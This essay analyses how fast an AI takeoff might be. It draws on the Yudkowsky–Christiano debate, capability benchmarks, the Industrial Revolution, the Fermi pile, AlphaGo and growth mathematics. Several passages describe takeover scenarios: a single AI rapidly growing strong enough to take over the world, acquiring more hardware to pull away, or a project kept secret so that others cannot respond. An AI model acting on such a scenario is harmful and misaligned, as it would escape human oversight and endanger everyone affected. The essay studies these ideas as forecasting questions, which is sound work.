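# What gradual gains in AI capability imply about the speed of a fast takeoff

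## What is an AI takeoff, and what would make one fast?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts, especially at building AI, to far surpassing them. Some researchers doubt that one will ever happen. Those who expect one disagree about whether it would last days, years or decades. Its length would determine how much time companies, governments and everyone else had to notice it and respond.

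AI has so far improved gradually, with each release somewhat better than the last, and many people infer that any takeoff will be slow too. Whether that follows depends partly on what "slow" means, and the main writers on the subject use the word very differently. Here, a fast takeoff means one that lasts about a year or less, though several authors draw the line elsewhere.

### The feedback loop

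The idea that AI might speed up its own development goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

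The loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, which means AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly enough to cover a company whose human staff still do almost everything, and a loop whose gains soon die out. In that broad sense the loop is already running, because developers use AI to write code for new AI systems, find better training algorithms and run experiments. The existence of a loop therefore matters much less than how strong it is and how long each cycle takes.

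The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work AI does. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* supposes that a programming assistant does 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, that later systems do 5 or 50 percent, and that an AI able to do anything people can do would do all of it. At 1 percent, the feedback is barely noticeable. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making it 10 percent faster to find things on the internet. If Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. Many companies that use their own products have a loop like this, and it doesn't lead to explosive growth. The feedback would be much stronger if the product did most of the company's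 work. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from the system itself.

The time each trip takes is easier to see in a physical case. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether such a reaction keeps growing depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. At first the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Pulling the rod out another twelve inches raised k to 1.0006, and the level then kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge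 late. If k had reached 1.0006 with only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The pile is a simple case in which a tiny change in the return on each round determines whether growth levels off or runs away, and the delay within each round then determines how fast the growth is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for the possibility of a very rapid takeoff since the 2000s, did not offer the pile as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

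Yudkowsky sketched what different values of k might mean for AI. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computation, so machines that improve themselves soon run out of worthwhile improvements. If k is slightly above 1, AI takes over more of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up gradually, which is disruptive but gives people some chance to react. If k is far above 1, an AI rewrites its own software or acquires much more hardware, and pulls away before anyone can build a new chip factory. The case for this last possibility is that an AI could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence, whereas people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons.

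### How fast is fast?

In 2014, Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between a machine reaching human-level intelligence and reaching superintelligence, which is far beyond human level. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, partly because a new human-level AI might find easy gains, for instance by reading the whole internet at high speed. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made the good point that an AI that reached human level by small steps would already have read most of the internet on the way. This objection removes one source of sudden gains but doesn't apply to the feedback loop itself.

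Yudkowsky's term for a very rapid takeoff is "FOOM". In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson described it as a single AI growing within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson estimated some sixty doublings of capability, or about one every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right, except perhaps for the very end of the process, and that he expected some years of work before an AI reached the critical point. A day later he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He reasoned that computers perform so many operations per second that a week and a century are not very far apart on their scale.

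So FOOM is a claim about location as well as speed, in which one project improves its own AI and leaves everyone else far behind. Hanson saw that speed still matters, because if a two-year FOOM became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the AI itself. As AI Impacts reports his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. If the four-year doubling does not come first, the takeoff is fast.

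Even this "slow" takeoff would be quick. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. If successive doublings took eight years, four years, two years and one year, the takeoff would still count as slow, but output would grow eightfold in the last seven years. Christiano expected years to pass between AI that could lift annual growth to 50 percent and AI that could lift it to 100 percent. He was not certain that the takeoff would be even this slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, by then the leading gradualist, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

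The same takeoff can therefore get different labels. A two-year takeoff would be moderate for Bostrom, fast enough for Yudkowsky's argument, and quite possibly slow for Christiano. By Christiano's test, a takeoff can count as slow even if AI abilities rise sharply within months. For example, output might first double over four years because of AI that is still worse than the best human experts, and AI might then surpass those experts within half a year.

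### When, how long, how smoothly, and in what

Much of the confusion comes from using one word to answer four separate questions.

A timeline is how long it will take AI to reach some milestone, such as the start of a takeoff. People often confuse this with the length of the takeoff, but either can be short while the other is long. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that the real disagreement has moved from timelines to takeoff length. Many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) within ten years, but they doubt that it will transform the physical world soon afterwards.

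How long a takeoff lasts depends a good deal on where one starts counting. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, points out that people with the very shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff after it look longer. An older forecast in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 25 percent, counting from AI that can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. When the same forecaster counted from 20 percent to 100 percent of the tasks in AI research and development, the chance was about 10 percent. Both figures describe the same expected future, but the forecaster expected AI to take over AI research earlier than other work, so the second period starts sooner and lasts longer.

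Progress is gradual, or continuous, when no step is much larger than one would expect from the earlier trend. Gradual progress can still be fast, and *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives image generation as an example. In 2014, programs called GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. No project had leapt ahead of the others. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. A takeoff can therefore be gradual or have jumps, and either kind can be fast or slow, which gives four possibilities.

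In a smooth and slow takeoff, AI might match human researchers in 2030, but each later gain would have to wait for new chip factories and for experiments that can't be sped up. Each year's models would beat the previous year's by about the usual margin, and AI wouldn't be far beyond people in every field until the late 2040s. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades because the AI needs more hardware than exists or has to learn from real-world events as they unfold.

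Now suppose a company hands its research over to its models in January. A somewhat better model is ready after eight weeks, another after seven, the next after six, and so on until a new one arrives every three weeks. This takeoff is smooth because each model improves on the one before by about the same amount, and fast because there have been ten by December. Until that January, the company's record of releases could be identical to the one in the slow case.

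Science fiction has made the jumpy and fast kind of takeoff familiar. *Foom & Doom 1* recalls a version that was common in debates ten or twenty years ago, the "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team with very little computing power builds an unimpressive program, which improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Nothing in the earlier work of the team or its rivals suggested that this would happen.

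A jumpy takeoff can also be slow, although few people discuss this case. For example, a laboratory might find one missing idea that takes its next model from mediocre assistant to the equal of the best human researchers, years ahead of the trend. But if each copy needed an entire data centre, only a handful could run at once, and they would speed up research very little. Reaching superintelligence could then take another fifteen years while the world built more chips.

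These distinctions explain why Raemon, a LessWrong writer, objects to Christiano's use of "slow" in a post called *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In a smooth takeoff, AI at every stage helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp one nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Because the smooth takeoff gets this help earlier, it may both arrive and finish sooner, and Raemon tentatively expects that it would on average. Policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have more time, so Raemon would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

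The complaint about the word is fair, but the claim about dates assumes that AI is equally hard to build in the two worlds being compared. It may not hold between two people's forecasts, because someone who expects smooth progress may also think the remaining problems are harder. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), saying that people with slow-takeoff views usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present.

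The fourth question is what to measure. A capability takeoff is rapid growth in what AI can do, while an impact takeoff is rapid growth in its effects on the world. Cotra measures impact by how many years' worth of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year. On the fast view Cotra describes, the capability takeoff comes first. AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve hardly faster than before, and then the world makes centuries' worth of technological progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop cannot run at full strength until AI also automates physical work, such as making chips, so the effects on the physical world appear early. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no impact takeoff at all, and think AI will only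 speed up research somewhat or keep it from slowing down.

The effects of AI can also look more sudden than the gains in ability behind them. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year. After three years it adds about 6 percent to the original output, which might be mistaken for ordinary strong growth. After five years it is as large as the whole original economy. Its growth rate stays the same throughout, and only its share of the total changes.

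### How people measure what AI can do

Since the effects of AI may lag behind its abilities, anyone who wants early warning of a takeoff has to measure abilities directly. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model earns a score. A benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, because once every leading model scores close to 100 percent, the scores can't be used to tell which is better. The same problem arises when they all score close to zero.

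One way around this is to combine many tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does with 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, compares the results of models that have taken the same tests to work out how hard each test is, then gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to the later GPT-5, so a single score means nothing on its own, but differences between scores and changes in how fast they rise are meaningful. Like the individual benchmarks, the index can overstate a model's capability if developers tune the model to do well on particular tests.

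A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. It does not measure how long the model itself works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. When the ECI was new, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would amount to about four doublings, or a factor of sixteen.

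Effective compute measures the input to AI development, while both of these measure its output. It is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the computation, and its algorithms get 2.5 times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises tenfold. The measure matters for takeoff because researchers, whether human or AI, can raise it by improving algorithms, without waiting for new chips.

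Outsiders can test only the models they have access to. If AI begins to speed up AI research, it will do so first through internal models, which a company's own staff can use but the public cannot. Some companies track their own progress. Notes on one of Anthropic's model cards, under the heading *Epoch AI*, describe how Anthropic adapted the ECI for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's version, the AECI, does not translate directly into an ECI score.

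On all these measures, whether progress looks gradual depends on how the scale is built. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because of the assumptions behind the scale. Similarly, a small rise in a benchmark score can accompany a very large gain in ability or hardly any. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that is a modelling choice, and it does not make every ten-point gain equally useful for AI research. Even if scores have risen in a straight line, the next ten points could be the ones that let a model take over most of a research team's work.

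## Do changes that history calls sudden feel sudden at the time?

A takeoff could look brief in the history books and still feel gradual to the people living through it. If rapid change usually feels gradual, then the fact that life with AI feels ordinary today is only weak evidence that nothing fast is under way. The Industrial Revolution, the usual example, fits this idea fairly well, though partly for reasons that would not apply to a fast takeoff.

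### Britain's take-off

Economists got the word "take-off" from the economic historian W. W. Rostow, whose book *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) placed every society in one of five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. *Historical growth modelling* reports that he dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802 and its drive to maturity to 1803–1850. On that dating, a child born at the start of the take-off was nineteen when it ended. Deane and Habakkuk (1963) were more cautious, but they too thought the crucial change came fairly quickly, certainly within the century after 1750 and probably in much less time.

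The statistics of the 1960s supported this picture. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated that income per head grew about three times as fast after 1800 as in the four decades before. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley reworked the figures and found much slower growth. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, compares the old and new estimates of growth in national income per head, in percent a year:

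| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

These small differences in annual growth compound. Average income nearly doubled between 1760 and 1830 at Deane and Cole's rates, but rose by a quarter at Crafts's, and by only 7 percent in the first forty years. In both series, growth reaches 2 percent a year only after 1830, when the Industrial Revolution was already over by historians' usual dating.

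Not everyone accepts the revision. Cotton grew so much faster than other industries that estimates of total industrial growth depend heavily on the share of industry assigned to it. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices had fallen faster than Crafts and Harley allowed, so output must have grown faster. On Cuenca's figures the whole economy was 75 percent larger in 1801 than in 1760, compared with 49 percent on Crafts's. The population grew by about 40 percent over the same period, so income per head rose by 25 percent on Cuenca's figures and 6 percent on Crafts's. Crafts and Harley replied that Cuenca's prices would make cotton a far larger industry in 1770 than anyone had thought. After reviewing newer evidence on employment, Crafts concluded that productivity within industry had grown faster than scholars believed in the 1980s, but that the slow-growth view of the whole economy still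 held in most respects.

Even so, some parts of the economy grew very fast. Between 1760 and 1800 cotton output rose by 7.6 percent a year, enough to multiply it eighteenfold. Iron output rose by 4.1 percent a year, but leather output rose by only 0.6 percent. Traditional activities such as leatherworking, farming and baking made up close to 90 percent of the economy in 1760.

Mokyr imagines an economy in which a modern sector starts at 10 percent of output and grows by 4 percent a year, while the rest grows by 1 percent. Total growth starts at 1.3 percent a year and is only 1.39 percent after a decade. The modern sector takes fifty years to reach a third of the economy and seventy-four to reach half. Mokyr concludes that a sudden jump like the one Rostow described was mathematically impossible for the economy as a whole, however abruptly the modern sector changed.

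Gradualists in the AI debate have used British output as evidence. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander presents it as a smooth exponential curve and jokes that there seems to have been no Industrial Revolution at all. The curve is good evidence that the British economy grew gradually, but it reveals little about how quickly people learned to spin cotton by machine, because the industries that were changing fast were too small to bend it.

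### What people at the time noticed

Several historians have argued that people living through the Industrial Revolution did not know it, since the leading economists and novelists before 1830 hardly mention it. Mokyr thinks this argument is plainly false and comes from reading too few authors. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when the change had barely begun. Thomas Malthus was mainly interested in population and farming. Jane Austen lived mostly in the south of England, far from the mills.

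Others noticed a good deal of change. David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* because he worried about its effect on employment. In 1814 the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the previous thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". The change was hard to miss in parts of the West Midlands, where coal-fired blast furnaces arrived in 1766. Within a generation their flames lit the night sky and their smoke darkened the day. People began to call the district the Black Country.

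In 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress of manufacturing was a temporary burst or would continue. The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo knew the new technology well, but that most political economists of the time rejected the idea of sustained growth, largely on theoretical grounds. The phrase "industrial revolution" became popular only after 1884, when Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in print.

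Most people would have felt the Industrial Revolution through their wages, if at all, and wages rose slowly. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) starts from 1770, just after Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine and James Watt an improved steam engine. Over the next fifty years, real wages rose by about 12 percent, or roughly a fifth of one percent a year, and output per worker rose by about 16 percent. The highest estimate Crafts mentions from other scholars, a 46.5 percent rise in wages between 1780 and 1840, is still little more than half a percent a year.

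The larger effect was to prevent a fall in wages. Britain's population grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates from earlier responses of wages to population that this growth should have pushed real wages down by about 25 percent. Instead, they rose slightly. This was a good result for a country under that much pressure, but a weaver in 1820 could not have known what the same work would have paid without the new machines.

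The historian Jonathan Hughes thought that anything lasting seventy years is hard to call abrupt, and that the seventy years of the Industrial Revolution passed no more quickly for the British than the past seventy have for anyone else. Mokyr grants that this has some merit, but replies that the changes between 1760 and 1830 were far greater than those of the previous seventy years in almost every respect. Both can be right, because the change was fast compared with earlier centuries but slow compared with a human life, and people mostly judge speed against their own lives.

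### A reactor and a Go program

Paul Christiano has argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, so the world will already be changing when the most powerful systems arrive. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker precursor almost always exists but asks how long before the more powerful version it appears. He says that Fermi's team had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction one hour before it had one that could. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew a little more slowly.

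The physics of the pile explains why the last step made so much difference. While k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, is below 1, every stray neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out. The chain contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once k passes 1, a chain can grow without limit. This is why Yudkowsky objects when Christiano says that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In a feedback loop, going from 0.999 to 1.001 completely changes the result, and it need not take years.

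The people in the room were not surprised. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* describes how Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments as the control rod came out. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, team members Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson had taken measurements the day before and were certain that the pile would sustain itself once they withdrew the rods. Officials in Washington were already negotiating with DuPont over a plant based on the same unproven principle, and that plant became a $350 million project.

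Outsiders saw none of this, because the project was secret and a pile just short of the critical point had no effect outside the laboratory. At first, the successful pile had no effect outside it either. Most people learned what nuclear chain reactions could do in August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The First Pile*, the project's records contained no narrative history of the Chicago experiment until the autumn of 1946, when its administrators had one prepared for the press.

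AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a more recent case with better measurements. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The public found out in January 2016, through an article in *Nature*. Until then, forecasts had put a win over a professional at least a decade away, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016).

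In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade. Go professionals had studied its October games and gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game, according to University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison, who had worked on the program. AlphaGo won four of the five games. Maddison recalled that the main feeling at the press conference after the first game was shock. The team felt relieved and excited, because internal tests had already given them some confidence.

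The professionals had probably judged the October games quite well. DeepMind (2017) later rated successive versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. It rated the version that beat Fan Hui at about 3100 and the one that beat Lee at about 3700. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) put Lee at around 3500. On these figures, the October version would have beaten Lee in about 9 percent of games, and the March version in about 76 percent. Ratings based partly on games between programs may not apply exactly to human opponents, but the calculation suggests that the professionals went wrong by judging Lee's opponent from a version that was five months out of date.

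Even outside observers disagree about how big the leap was. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a break in the trend, and the president of the British Go Association called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing the day before the match with Lee, was less impressed. Other Go programs had also begun to use neural networks, and one from Facebook had climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more computing power than any earlier Go program was known to use. On a single graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals. In 2011, the forecaster Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend to predict superhuman play within four years, and he was off by about one year.

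Brundage's evidence makes AlphaGo look less like a break in what was technically possible, but the event was still sudden for the public, because outsiders couldn't know how much computing power and talent DeepMind was putting into Go. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that, after the fact, one can always find some measure on which progress formed a straight line. That is a fair complaint about many historical graphs, but DeepMind was testing AlphaGo's strength before the match, when the results could still have changed someone's mind.

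### What makes the difference

All these cases involved gradual steps. The Industrial Revolution felt gradual mainly because its steps were spread over several generations and anyone could see them by visiting a mill or buying cheaper cloth. The steps towards a working reactor were minutes or days apart, and only a small team could follow them. AlphaGo took months to improve from a strong professional's level to Lee's. This felt gradual inside DeepMind because the team could keep testing it, but the public saw its level only twice, in January and in March.

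People also notice gradual progress only when the steps affect something they care about. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The rate of improvement is the same throughout, but nobody outside the field has any reason to pay attention until the last step. Even a well-informed person following the benchmark might not know which tripling would matter.

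People can also notice a change and still respond too slowly. Christiano expected that people would probably be alarmed well before the most powerful AI arrived. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky points to Covid, which spread in fairly predictable waves. Everyone knew about it, yet American regulators kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. If institutions react as slowly to a takeoff, they could have too little time even if it is visible for a while.

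### Altman's "gentle singularity"

The best-known claim that a takeoff would feel gradual comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had already started and was so far much less strange than one might expect. He observed that people go quickly from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He argued that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve, and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". To test this, he suggested that readers compare how the idea of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt.

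Altman is right that an exponential curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it. But that is true whether the doubling time is ten years or ten days, and only with the slower doubling would people have time to retrain, pass laws or find out what had gone wrong. The years from 2020 to 2025 felt manageable partly because new products arrived months apart, which left plenty of time to try each one. Altman does not expect that pace to last. In the same essay, he raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, and suggests that the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next.

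Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that if a takeoff had begun, the present was the "calm before the storm". He argued that having superintelligence makes the world strange, but being close to building it does not. He also doubted that people had got used to AI. They were busy, so they had picked up a few easy uses and ignored the rest, and even he had not found time to work out everything the latest models could do. He expected the singularity to go past with a "whoosh", leaving little chance to manage it while it happened.

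Mowshowitz's point about the calm is well supported. A world without superintelligence feels normal whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, so that feeling doesn't help much in deciding which is true. The "whoosh" is a forecast that depends on a fast takeoff, which he assumes more than he defends in the essay.

Altman had reported hearing from scientists that AI made them two or three times more productive, and Robin Hanson asked why, if so, their wages had not risen as much. Zvi put the question to an AI model. Its answer was that contracts and institutions keep wages fixed for years and that employers keep part of the gain. The British record gives some support to both sides. Wages did lag a little behind output per worker, but they rose so slowly before 1830 mainly because output per worker had hardly risen either. Flat wages may therefore mean that a technology has not spread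 far, or that people overstate what it does for them. They are weak evidence of how fast the technology itself is improving.

Altman also takes comfort from history, citing how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution as an example of how well people adapt. But the Industrial Revolution took much longer than a fast takeoff would. If the seventy years from 1760 to 1830 had been compressed into one calendar year, Arkwright and Watt would have patented their machines in mid-February, and Smith would have published in late March. Colquhoun would have recorded his astonishment in early October, and Ricardo would have added his chapter on machinery in November. The first novels about factory life would have appeared the following February, after the revolution had ended. Crafts and Harley would have corrected the growth figures about two years after that.

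People would not have written or thought any faster in the compressed version, so most of these reactions would have come later still. Cotton output would have risen eighteenfold in less than seven months, and nobody who spun, wove or sold cloth would have called that gradual. In the real Industrial Revolution, many families could adjust over generations, as children learned trades that had not existed when their parents were young. In the compressed one, the same people would have had to learn a new trade by the summer and perhaps another by the autumn. And if one company had kept all the new machines on its own premises until December, everyone else would have spent most of the year unaware that anything unusual was happening.

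## Can progress be smooth at every step and still be very fast?

If the Industrial Revolution had taken a single year, progress would have been very fast even though no step was larger. It is harder to see how AI progress that has been gradual and fairly slow could become very fast without a jump. Simple mathematics shows that this can happen if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

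### One equation

Models of takeoff often start from a single equation:

rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here A is AI capability on some numerical scale. The constant k sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the k of the nuclear reactor. The growth exponent p determines how much progress speeds up as capability rises. If p is 0, better AI does not speed up progress. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, and if p is 2, it quadruples the rate.

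Each doubling of capability requires twice as large a gain as the one before, but progress is 2ᵖ times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2ᵖ times as long. The table gives the results for several values of p, where A₀ is the starting capability.

| p | Capability after time t | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₀ + kt | 2 times as long |
| 0.5 | (√A₀ + kt/2)² | 1.41 times as long |
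| 1 | A₀ × eᵏᵗ | the same |
| 1.5 | A₀/(1 − t/T)² | 0.71 times as long |
| 2 | A₀/(1 − t/T) | half as long |

When p is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like savings that earn a fixed rate of interest. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2, so infinitely many doublings fit before the date T. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at T, which mathematicians call a singularity.

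A value of p above 1 does not guarantee a fast takeoff. If the first doubling takes a year, the vertical line is two years away when p is 2, about three and a half years away when p is 1.5, fifteen years away when p is 1.1, and about 145 years away when p is 1.01.

### Two curves that start out alike

Suppose one measure of capability grows exponentially and doubles every five years. Another follows the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t), where t is time in years, which is the equation above with p equal to 2. It also doubles in its first five years.

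| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 2.64 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.94 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 3.99 | 1,000 |

During the first doubling, the hyperbola lags the exponential by at most about 6 percent. After that, it pulls ahead. Ten doublings, which multiply capability by 1,024, take fifty years on the exponential and just under ten on the hyperbola. The last five of those doublings take less than four months in total on the hyperbola.

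Neither curve has a jump. If a company released a new model each time capability rose by 10 percent, it would need 73 releases to cover the ten doublings on either curve. The releases would be about eight months apart throughout on the exponential, while on the hyperbola the first would take eleven months and the last ones would be less than nine hours apart.

With perfect data, one could tell the curves apart early. The logarithm of an exponential plots as a straight line, and so does 1/A for a hyperbola with p equal to 2. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) applies the second test to population. In the example, 1/A falls by exactly 0.1 every year on the hyperbola, while on the exponential it goes from 1 to 0.87, 0.76, 0.66, 0.57 and 0.50. The two never differ by much more than 0.04 in those five years, so a fairly small error in measuring capability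 would hide the difference.

### Altman's smooth curve

When Altman called progress "one smooth curve", he meant "the long arc of exponential technological progress". If the curve really is exponential, he has a point. The exponential in the table doubles every five years, so someone in year 40 sees the same proportional growth as someone in year 0, only from a higher level. If people coped with one five-year stretch, that is some reason to expect they will cope with the next.

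On the hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve looks different from different points. In year 0 the next doubling will take five years. In year 5 it will take two and a half, in year 9 six months, and by year 9.9 about eighteen days. The curve would look the same from every point only to someone whose own life sped up along with it. Recalling how the years from 2020 to 2025 felt, as Altman suggests, doesn't help people decide which curve they are on, because an exponential and a hyperbola feel almost identical during the first doubling.

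His essay also gives reasons to doubt that the growth rate will stay constant. Altman expects technological progress to "keep accelerating", and AI research is not the only feedback loop he describes. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Even if that loop only produced a faster exponential, the earlier growth rate would no longer predict later growth. Altman nevertheless ends by hoping that humanity will "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

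In July 2026 Altman went further, telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A hyperbola has no such moment, because its growth rate rises steadily along the whole curve, with no unusual acceleration at any one time (*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, 2017). Altman was using the word loosely, as most people do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that "singularity" has become a common name for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, including one that follows an ordinary exponential.

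Hardly anyone expects a singularity in the strict sense, in which capability becomes infinite on a certain date. The computer scientist Ed Felten objected to this idea in the Princeton CITP blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano answered in the comments that the human population had done so over most of its history. Its annual growth rate rose from 0.001 percent to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, which correspond to doubling times of roughly 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought the useful question was whether they could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year.

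A fast takeoff needs only part of a hyperbolic curve. Real growth usually levels off into an S-shape as it reaches limits. One extrapolation had income per head becoming infinite in 2005, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) treats that date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence. But if AI capability followed the hyperbola in the table only as far as year 9.9, it would still grow a hundredfold, with nine-tenths of the gain coming in the last eleven months.

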